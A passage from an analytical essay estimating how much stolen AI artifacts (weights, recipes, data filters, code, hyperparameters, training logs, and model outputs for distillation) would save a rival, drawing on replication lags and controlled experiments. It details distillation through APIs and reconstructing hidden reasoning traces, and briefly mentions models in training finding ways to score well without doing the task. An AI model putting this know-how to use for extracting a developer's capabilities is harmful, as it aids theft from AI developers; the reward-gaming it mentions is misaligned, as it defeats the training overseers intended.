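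Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran once one had shown it was possible. Its first example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, before DeepMind had published the full method. The team knew the outline of the design, including its use of attention (the central mechanism in Transformers) and a component that handles rotated structures consistently. It did not know the exact architecture, the loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or the training techniques.

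The resulting system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted structures match real ones, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Its training took four weeks, so most of the seven months presumably went into designing it. Someone who had stolen DeepMind's code could have skipped much of that work and might have closed the gap in accuracy. But RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computation as AlphaFold 2, so missing know-how may not explain the whole gap. The advantage from the theft would also have been short-lived, because DeepMind published its method on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

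Laboratories replicated reasoning models faster. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and several others released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took about a tenth of o1's training computation, though the figure for o1 is speculative. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented the approach within about two weeks of the announcement.

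How long the replication took depends on what counts as matching o1-preview. The essay *How far behind are open models?* puts the time from o1-preview to R1 at 4.3 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined several benchmarks from that period and found that no open-weight model closed the gap until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, after 8.5 months. Closed rivals caught up sooner, ending o1's lead on Epoch AI's index after a little over three months.

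Even the fastest of these rivals built on existing work. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. Rivals could also add reasoning to base models they already had. The delay of about three months for a new training run, described earlier, applies mainly to innovations in pretraining, such as a better architecture. A rival with a good base model can copy a post-training method much sooner, so a stolen one may be useful almost immediately.

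Releasing a product reveals that it works, but before release that fact alone can be worth stealing. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for about four months. A rival that learned the result at the start of that period could have begun hiring and ordering chips about four months before everyone else.

### How far behind rivals are now

Most estimates of the current lag count the time since a frontier model first reached the score of a follower's best model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December 2026 using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day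 until a better open model appears, so a figure for a single date can mislead.

Epoch AI's average of four months for early 2026 avoids that problem, but it uses a lenient standard, under which a model has caught up if the leader is not statistically significantly better. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average rose to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

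CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found a longer lag, placing DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models. This may be partly because two of its nine benchmarks were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them. The newsletter Interconnects points out that these two had a huge effect on CAISI's overall result. It adds that CAISI and Epoch AI both test coding in a simple setup, without the software tools that the models train with, so neither measures how well the models perform in practice.

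| Estimate | Models compared | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and US | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open-weight and closed, as agents | Up to August 2026 | 4.8–6 months |
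| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, and closed | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

A follower can match the leader on one skill and still be well behind overall. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on a front-end coding test. On the broader index Raschka used, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

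These figures mix open-weight developers with Chinese ones, but the two groups largely overlap. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models need to match the first closed model of each new kind halved from chatbots to reasoning models, and halved again from reasoning models to agents. Three periods are weak evidence of a trend, and the choice of models and benchmarks was partly subjective. The China comparison does fit the idea that catching up used to take longer. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, the longest lag in that comparison, while their average lag has been seven months.

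A shortage of computing power still delays followers. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to chips overseas. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts such access. The same story, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), also describes an obstacle that was absent from the GPT-3 cases. Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November, but has fallen behind schedule partly because US companies have become better at preventing distillation. How much distillation speeds up followers is disputed. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they suggest that a lack of chips or of a strong teacher model can delay a follower even when it already knows how to train a large model.

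### How a short lag limits the gain from theft

If a rival would match a model in four months anyway, theft can save it at most four months. Open-weight models put a similar limit on what theft gains rivals that could never replicate a frontier model themselves, such as a company without researchers, because they can wait until a comparable model is available to download.

The limit starts from the day of the theft, which may come well before the model's release. Roughly,

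months saved ≤ W + L − R

where W is the time from the theft to the developer's release, L is the rival's lag after release if it steals nothing, and R is the time the thief still needs after the theft. For someone who steals the finished weights, R is close to zero. For someone who steals the recipe for a new base model, it includes a training run of about three months.

According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, assuming its training ended in mid-February 2026. The table compares a thief who took GPT-4's recipe when its training finished with one who took a 2026 model's recipe at the same stage. It uses the Chinese lag behind GPT-4 for the first thief and the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro for the second.

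| Months | GPT-4 | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| From theft to release (W) | 7 | 4 |
| Lag after release without theft (L) | 14 | 3 |
| Thief's own training run (R) | 3 | 3 |
| Most the theft could save | 18 | 4 |

If the theft happens on the day of release, the 2026 figure falls to about zero, because the thief's training run would take as long as waiting for an equally good open model. The thief could still gain something by training a model for its own purposes. The figures also assume that the thief has enough chips to finish training in three months. With fewer chips, R grows and the recipe saves less time, while stolen weights would still save the full seven months.

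The gain would be larger if the developer never released its best model. The public lag measures only the distance to publicly available models, and both Epoch AI and Raschka note that leading laboratories may keep better ones private.

A more serious objection is that today's lag may already include the benefits of theft. As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Chinese developers draw on domestic chips, talent and data, but also on smuggled chips, distillation from US models, purchased reinforcement-learning environments and espionage. If stolen material has shortened the lag to three or four months, a rival without any would be further behind, and the thefts together would be worth more than the current lag suggests. The GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 cases are less affected by this problem, but they are much older.

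The limit applies to each model separately. A rival with lasting access to a developer's systems could save a few months on every generation and stay that much closer to the frontier while the access lasted. With enough computing power, it could also combine the stolen techniques with its own and overtake the developer, and the lag doesn't limit how much it could gain that way.

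## Experiments on training data, code, hyperparameters and logs

Meta had newer chips, different software and its own data when it rebuilt GPT-3, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the 23 months. A controlled experiment varies one artifact and holds the rest fixed, so it better shows how much that artifact would help a thief. Researchers have run such experiments on data, code and hyperparameters, nearly always with models far smaller than frontier models. The evidence on logs is only indirect.

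### Data-curation contests

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a contest in which only the training data varies. Entrants start from a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. They choose which documents to keep, or mix in documents from elsewhere, and then train a model with the organisers' architecture, code and settings. Each model is tested on 53 tasks. Because the training setup is the same for every entrant, a clear difference in scores is probably due to the data.

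The organisers ran 416 experiments of their own and found that some steps of data preparation matter much more than others. Extracting the text from web pages with a better tool, instead of using the archive's own extracted text, raised the average score on a core set of 22 tests by at least 2.5 points. Two ways of removing duplicates gave results within 0.2 points of each other. With model size and the amount of data fixed, changing the details of the quality filter, a small model that scores each document, raised accuracy on MMLU, a test with four options per question, from 35% to 44%. Guessing gets 25%, so the better filter nearly doubled the margin over chance. That filter was a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of adjacent words, and much of its success came from a careful choice of good and bad examples to train it on.

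Li and colleagues used their best dataset to train a model with 7 billion weights that scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. That ratio probably overstates the value of the data alone, because the two models also differ in their recipes, and Meta trained its small model for much longer than the most compute-efficient length. The comparison of filters has fewer confounding differences, but its results are harder to convert into money.

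A filter like this is a small file that is easy to copy and can change a model's scores a great deal. But finding a good one is cheap, because candidates can be tested on small models. Datasets ranked in largely the same order at small scales as at the 7-billion-weight scale, with a correlation of 0.84 for models of about 400 million weights and 0.96 for models of 1.4 billion. A run at the smallest scale takes 26 hours on one H100 chip, so at $2 an hour, testing 100 filters would cost about $5,200. Testing them at the next scale would cost about $48,000. A thief who takes the finished filter saves roughly that much in computing, plus the salaries of the people who would have come up with the candidates.

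Li and colleagues also published their filtered dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens, and later public datasets have built on their methods. Patel and Han's comparison, which found that better data was worth a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, likewise used only public datasets. The value of a stolen corpus is its advantage over the best public datasets. No published experiment has measured that advantage, because no frontier company has submitted its private data for such a comparison.

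### Which data a rival can buy

Web text is only part of what developers train on, and the other parts are harder to get for free.

| Kind of data | How a rival can get it without theft | What theft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Download it or license it | Little, except for private or unusual sources |
| Filters and filtered text | Use public ones, or pay for small experiments | Any advantage over the public versions, and the processing |
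| Expert-written examples | Hire specialists or a data company | The fees, and the months of recruiting and checking |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Buy them or build them | Tasks that are not for sale, and tested graders |

Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor hire specialists in mathematics, medicine, law and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. A rival with money can buy similar work from them. It can also replace some of this work with the outputs of a stronger model, usually at a lower price. Li and colleagues' finding that human judgements of quality had limited value in selecting web pages does not carry over to examples that experts write themselves. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing the same model trained on a leading developer's expert examples with one trained on purchased examples.

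Reinforcement-learning environments are for sale too. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Scale AI reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved them. The paper also argues that stronger models help people prepare training tasks faster. If so, environments should become cheaper to make, and a thief would save less by copying them. But environments that a developer builds from its own work may have no equivalent on the market. A well-tested grader is also valuable in itself, because models in training find ways to score well without doing the task, and a developer may have spent months closing such loopholes.

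How much a stolen environment helps depends on how good the thief's model already is. Many reinforcement-learning methods have the model attempt each task several times and then reinforce whatever the better attempts did. If all the attempts pass or all of them fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that task. With k attempts and a probability p of passing each one, the chance of a mixed result is

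chance of a useful task = 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

With eight attempts per task, a model that passes half the time gets some passes and some failures on 99% of tasks, compared with about 8% for a model that passes 1% of the time. Tasks that are hard for a frontier model could therefore be mostly useless to a weaker one until it had trained on easier tasks. A thief with a strong base model, stolen or downloaded, would gain much more from the same files.

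This is only arithmetic, and it leaves out how well skills transfer between tasks. Environments may be among the most valuable data a developer has, but no public experiment has compared a leading developer's environments with ones on the market using the same model and training method, so the size of the gain from stealing them is unknown.

### A description compared with the code itself

A thief who wants a technique might get a sentence about it, a design document or the working code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI agents could do with different amounts of detail.

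The researchers used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model of 124 million weights to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. By May 2025, contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three and published the code for each of 21 successive records. Some of the improvements also work at larger scales. The best known is Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) that a participant developed for the speedrun. Developers have since used it to train much larger models.

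Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives an agent the code for one record and asks it to match the next. The agent may also get a description of the change, as pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), as ordinary text or as a short paper. The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new time)

If the old record takes 10 minutes, the new one takes 8, and the agent's version takes 9.2, the agent has recovered 40% of the speedup. The table gives average scores for four models. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's attempts.

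| What the agent received | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% |
| Text | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Zhao and colleagues also reran the contributors' code on their cluster and nearly matched the original record times. Someone who steals the code would therefore get close to 100% of the speed-up on similar hardware. The best agent recovered about 40% of the speed-up from pseudocode. With a plain description, it recovered not much more than agents did with no description. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single description than without one, apparently because it tried complex changes and produced code that failed.

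Errors also accumulated when o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier code. Given all three descriptions, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the contributors' code for the previous record instead, it recovered about 60% of the second speed-up. A thief working from a series of stolen documents could have the same problem, while one with the codebase would start each step from working code.

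A rival laboratory's engineers would probably have done much better than these agents with the same text. The speedrun code is also a single file that runs on one machine, while a frontier codebase has to coordinate thousands of chips. The experiment shows that much can be lost in turning a description into a working program, but the percentages are specific to the agents of early 2025.

### What better coding agents do to the value of code

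Agents have improved a great deal since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Nobody appears to have published speedrunning benchmark results for 2026 models, so there are no current figures for each level of description. Several other experiments suggest what has changed.

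The research company Prime Intellect used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes and lets agents change only the optimizer and related settings. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 chip-hours, and reached 2,930 steps against a human baseline of 2,990. A later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, cut the agents off from the internet and gave them no description of the known improvements. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the record. The open-weight Kimi K3 closed 52%.

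On a small problem, an agent can now match most of the improvement that people had made, without seeing their code, using about 1,700 chip-hours. Prime Intellect found that the winning ingredients all resembled published methods, which were probably in the models' training data, so the agent did not have to invent much. A secret technique unlike any published method would be harder to recover this way. The 82% is not comparable with the shares in the speedrunning benchmark, because the gap spans many improvements and an agent could close it with a different combination from the one people used.

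A newer kind of test uses a technique that the model can't have seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to come up with a better post-training method. The experiment compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the technique's gain, after an adjustment for the extra time its method took, and Fable achieved none of it.

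Epoch AI then tested models that knew the idea. GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorised details of the paper, and it got the best score by partly reimplementing the technique. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. In another test, the researchers gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result. A published paper holds far more detail than a rumour or a sentence from a departing employee, so this is fairly strong evidence that a description of a new method is less useful than its code, though it covers only one technique and a handful of runs.

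AI agents do much better at routine engineering than at open-ended research. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train small models. The agents did everything from preparing the data to submitting a trained checkpoint, and they improved on the base model in all seven benchmarks. In one run, Claude Code raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 10% to 65% within four hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days to pursue the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results.

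These findings fit together if code has two kinds of value. Some code saves typing, such as a data loader or a standard fine-tuning script, and an agent can now write it cheaply. Other code records the small decisions that make a delicate method work, and Epoch AI's agents could not reliably work these out even when given the paper. Stealing the first kind is quickly becoming less useful. The second kind is still worth stealing for now, but a thief has to find it in a large codebase.

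The same trend makes a stolen idea more useful, because a rival needs fewer engineers to try it out. A one-sentence insight that would once have taken a team a month to test may take a few agents a weekend. But better agents could also shorten the time an insight stays secret, because competing laboratories that use similar agents to search for improvements may find the same ones without stealing anything. Prime Intellect observed that almost every model found the same winning ideas, and that the models differed mainly in how carefully they ran their experiments.

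### Why public formulas make stolen hyperparameters less valuable

Hyperparameters are easy to steal, since an employee could memorise the important ones. If the learning rate is too high, training may become unstable and fail, and if it is too low, the model learns slowly and wastes compute. Testing many values on the full-sized model would take as much compute as many final training runs, so developers tune small models and use the results to work out suitable values for the large one.

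In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI published muTransfer, a method for tuning hyperparameters on a small model and copying them to a large one. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate changes as the layers get wider. Their method scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate with its width, so that the best setting stays roughly the same. They tuned a model of 40 million weights and copied its settings to one of 6.7 billion. The tuning used about 7% as much compute as one training run of the large model. The large model outperformed the original GPT-3 model of the same size.

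muTransfer requires changes to how the network starts out, and it does not give the best batch size or say how the settings should change with the amount of data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, got around this by brute force. They trained 3,700 models, which took nearly a million GPU-hours and cost over $1 million, and fitted formulas to the settings that worked best:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

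batch size = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

N is the number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. For a model of 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, these "Step Law" formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Ten times as many weights would cut the learning rate to about a fifth, while ten times as much data would double it and almost quadruple the batch.

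To check the formulas, the researchers trained 120 models of that size with different settings. The formulas' choice gave a loss, or training error, within 0.09% of the best result. A formula that OpenAI published in 2020 was about 0.95% off. These percentages look tiny, but loss falls slowly as compute grows. The same OpenAI study found that loss fell roughly with the 0.05 power of compute, which allows a conversion:

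wasted compute ≈ (1 + loss difference)^(1/0.05) − 1

By this measure, the 2020 formula wastes about 21% of the compute and Step Law about 2%. A thief who stole perfect settings for this model would have gained a multiplier of about 1.2 over a rival using the 2020 formula. Once Step Law was public, that multiplier fell to about 1.02. The conversion is rough, and at larger scales, where the loss curve flattens, the same difference in loss would correspond to more wasted compute.

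A rival may not need the exact numbers anyway. Li and colleagues found a broad plateau around the best settings, where small errors do little harm. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) shows mathematically that if a developer tunes the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum (how much each update carries over from earlier ones) together, many combinations come close to the best. A rival can therefore do well with settings quite unlike the developer's. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds a formula that separates the number of training steps from the batch size. It can predict the loss when the batch size is not the best one, for example because a larger one runs more efficiently on the cluster.

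Public formulas don't replace all of a developer's tuning. Li and colleagues used models of at most 1 billion weights and an optimizer called AdamW, whereas some recent developers use Muon. The report on one such model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), describes new experiments with models of about 5 and 10 billion weights. The resulting formula depended strongly on which dataset the researchers used to measure the loss. At a batch size of 33 million tokens, it gave a learning rate of 0.00051. The published formula for Laguna, another model trained with Muon, gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for its different training schedule. Of the public reports that the AliceAI team reviewed, only Laguna's contained an explicit formula for the learning rate.

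Two learning rates that differ by a factor of 1.6 may give similar results if performance is flat across a wide range of rates, but a developer about to spend $100 million on a run would want to be sure. Stolen settings would reassure the developer, because they come from a full-scale run that did not fail. They are more useful still for post-training, which none of these formulas cover. The Olmo team tried four learning rates at one post-training stage, and knowing which to use in advance would have saved it about $55,000.

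### What a training log teaches

A training log records what went wrong, while a recipe lists only what the developer finally did, so a log could spare a thief some failed experiments. If the developer split its computing budget between experiments and final training as OpenAI did, a log that let the thief repeat a quarter of the experiments instead of half would lower the thief's computing bill from 55% to about 32% of the developer's.

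Meta published a detailed example in 2022, when it released the logbook of the team that trained OPT-175B. The logbook runs to more than 100 pages, much of it about failures. Early runs were repeatedly unstable, and the engineers eventually moved to settings closer to those of GPT-3 and Megatron-LM. During the main run, hardware faults led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. When the loss shot up, the engineers found that they could often recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. They also tried replacing AdamW with a simpler optimizer, saw progress stall, and switched back.

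A rival that read the logbook in advance could have skipped the unstable settings and the simpler optimizer, and it would have known to keep spare machines and save checkpoints often. It would have learned little of this from the finished recipe. But much of the logbook would have been useless to anyone else because it deals with faults in one cluster.

Records of failed experiments can also mislead a thief. Prime Intellect stresses that a negative result applies only to the recipe it was tested in. Claude Opus 5 set a new personal best by revisiting a setting it had tuned before other parts of its recipe changed. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. A thief who read "tried, did not help" in either agent's notes would have dropped a good idea. Logs are therefore most useful to a thief who also has the code and can see exactly what the developer tried.

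No published experiment measures how much a log would help an adversary. A simple test would be to give two groups of agents the same starting code, give only one group the notes from earlier runs, and compare how much compute each group needs to reach the same result. Prime Intellect has released the traces and scratchpads from its runs, which could be used for a small version of this test.

### Conversations and agent records

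Developers also keep logs of users' conversations with their models. Unlike training logs, which engineers read, these conversations can become training data. They show what people ask for, how they phrase it, and whether they were satisfied or had to ask again. Researchers have released collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each with about a million real conversations, but those involve older models. A leading developer has far more conversations, including long sessions in which customers correct a model's work on real projects.

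Records of agents at work may be even more valuable. They contain the task, each command the agent ran, what happened, and often whether the result passed a test. A thief could train a model to imitate the successful records, or turn the tasks into new reinforcement-learning environments if the records include enough of the original files. Part of the value of the successful records comes from distillation, because a strong model produced them. Measuring the rest would require comparing real users' tasks with synthetic ones while keeping the teacher model the same. No such comparison using a frontier developer's private records is public.

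## Experiments on training from another model's outputs

Developers sell their models' outputs, so researchers can buy them as easily as a rival can. There is therefore more experimental evidence on distillation than on stolen code or logs.

### How a student learns from a teacher's answers

The rival gathers prompts, such as mathematics problems or coding tasks, sends each one to the teacher and saves the answer. It then fine-tunes the student on the pairs. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely. The loss for one token is

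loss = −log q(teacher's token)

where q is the probability the student gave to that token.

Classical distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its text:

loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to "so", 30% to "thus" and 10% to "but", and happens to write "thus". From this example, a student trained only on the text learns to favour "thus", while one trained on the probabilities learns to favour "so". With enough answers, the text-only student would also learn to favour "so", since the teacher would write it about 60% of the time. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes distillation slower and noisier but does not prevent it.

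Most APIs withhold token probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out classical distillation from a commercial model, and he describes the current practice as a form of synthetic data. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) adds that many providers once returned these probabilities but restricted them because outsiders could use them to infer some of a model's parameters. Even with full access to the probabilities, the teacher and student may divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities do not correspond directly.

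### Copying ChatGPT's style

In 2023, several teams reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and the crowd workers often missed the errors.

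Training on more conversations barely improved the student, but starting from a larger base model helped. Narrow imitation also worked much better than broad imitation. About 6,000 question-and-answer pairs on Wikipedia-style facts brought a student close to ChatGPT on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take far more data or a much better base model, both of which rivals now have access to.

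Simple imitation of chat answers still achieves little. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and had another model rate the results. On prompts like those used in training, the largest model's rating rose from 50.0 to 50.6, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. On one set of unfamiliar prompts, it fell from 49.1 to 48.2. These ratings are a poor measure of ability, though, because every model, from 3 billion weights up to GPT-5-Chat, scored between 44 and 53 on the training-style prompts.

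### What changed with reasoning models

Unlike a short answer, a reasoning trace shows how the teacher model broke down a hard problem, what it tried and how it checked its work. The same next-token training can therefore teach a method as well as a result. Answers in mathematics and coding are easy to check, so a developer can discard traces that end in wrong answers before training.

DeepSeek showed how much training on another model's outputs can achieve when it released R1 in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples produced with R1, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning examples. These student models had no reinforcement learning of their own. The table gives scores that Epoch AI collected for R1 and four of the Qwen student models. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school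 students, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
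| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so it is much larger than the 32B student despite the similar figures. That student kept 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA. The 1.5B student kept 36% and 47%, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But it scored 83.9% on MATH, so a single benchmark can make distillation look much better or worse than it is.

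DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base as R1, scored 39.2% on AIME and 59.1% on GPQA, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The 7B student beat this much larger model by 16 points on AIME but trailed it by 10 on GPQA. A small model seems to learn how to work through problems from traces more easily than it learns knowledge, which it has less room to store. This fits the 2023 results, in which imitation did little for factual recall unless the training data covered the same kind of facts.

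DeepSeek had unlimited access to R1, including its reasoning traces, and could choose the best samples. A rival collecting outputs from a protected model would probably do somewhat worse with the same number of samples.

### How much computing a rival saves

In Epoch AI's reading of the R1 results, distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude. Across a broad range of skills, it guesses that the saving is several-fold. It has two pieces of evidence for this:

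- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what it contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that need a lot of knowledge.

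Both examples are weak evidence about theft. OpenAI can train its small models on full output probabilities and unhidden reasoning traces, which a rival cannot get through the API. The examples also measure different quantities, tokens and weights, and it is unclear how to convert either into compute.

If "several-fold" means about fourfold, training on outputs would gain a rival as much as 8 to 28 months of secrets, at the 5% to 20% a month estimated earlier. But the saving mainly helps the rival catch up with the teacher model, while a stolen insight may also help it build a better model than the teacher. Epoch AI doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power.

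Distillation also can't shorten pretraining, which accounts for much of the time needed to replicate a model, because the student has to start from a pretrained model. Outputs can shorten only post-training and the work of preparing data for it. DeepSeek avoided pretraining its small students by starting from models that other companies had released. A rival can do the same, but the quality of the best base model it can download or train will limit its student.

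### What answers, summaries and traces are worth

R1 shows its traces to users, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now return only the answer and, at most, a summary of the reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much a student model learns from each kind of output. They asked a teacher model 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, coding and logic, then fine-tuned two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on its outputs. They also tried training on reconstructed traces, which a helper model writes to fit the question, the answer and any summary. These traces need not match the teacher's real reasoning.

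The first teacher was R1, whose real traces are available for comparison. The table shows scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and JEEBench, which has physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The helper that reconstructed the traces had learned from a reasoning model much weaker than R1.

| Training data from R1 | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
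|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers only | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Answers with summaries | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| Traces reconstructed from answers | 66.4% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| Traces reconstructed from answers and summaries | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| Full traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Training on answers alone was almost useless, and it made Qwen worse. Full traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 15.4 points, traces reconstructed with the help of summaries raised it by 8.0, and traces reconstructed from answers alone raised it by 1.4. Llama's results on MATH500 follow a similar pattern. Qwen's MATH500 scores are less informative because its developers seem to have already optimised it for that kind of problem.

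The reconstructed traces may work because a student model can learn from the structure of the reasoning even when the details are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that the structure of a trace may matter more than its correctness.

None of this training helped much with coding. On LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, training on full traces raised Qwen's score from 28.9% to 33.2% and lowered Llama's from 13.1% to 9.8%. The students also scored far below R1, which got 91.6% on MATH500 and 87.1% on JEEBench. DeepSeek's own 7B student, trained on about 80 times as many examples, came much closer to R1 in mathematics, so a rival with a large collection of outputs should expect better results than these small experiments achieved.

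Zhang and colleagues then used a commercial teacher that hides its traces, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. This time they compared a weak helper with one that had learned from R1. They also trained students directly on traces from the two publicly downloadable models behind the helpers.

| Training data | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
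| Its answers with summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Reconstructed traces, weak helper | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
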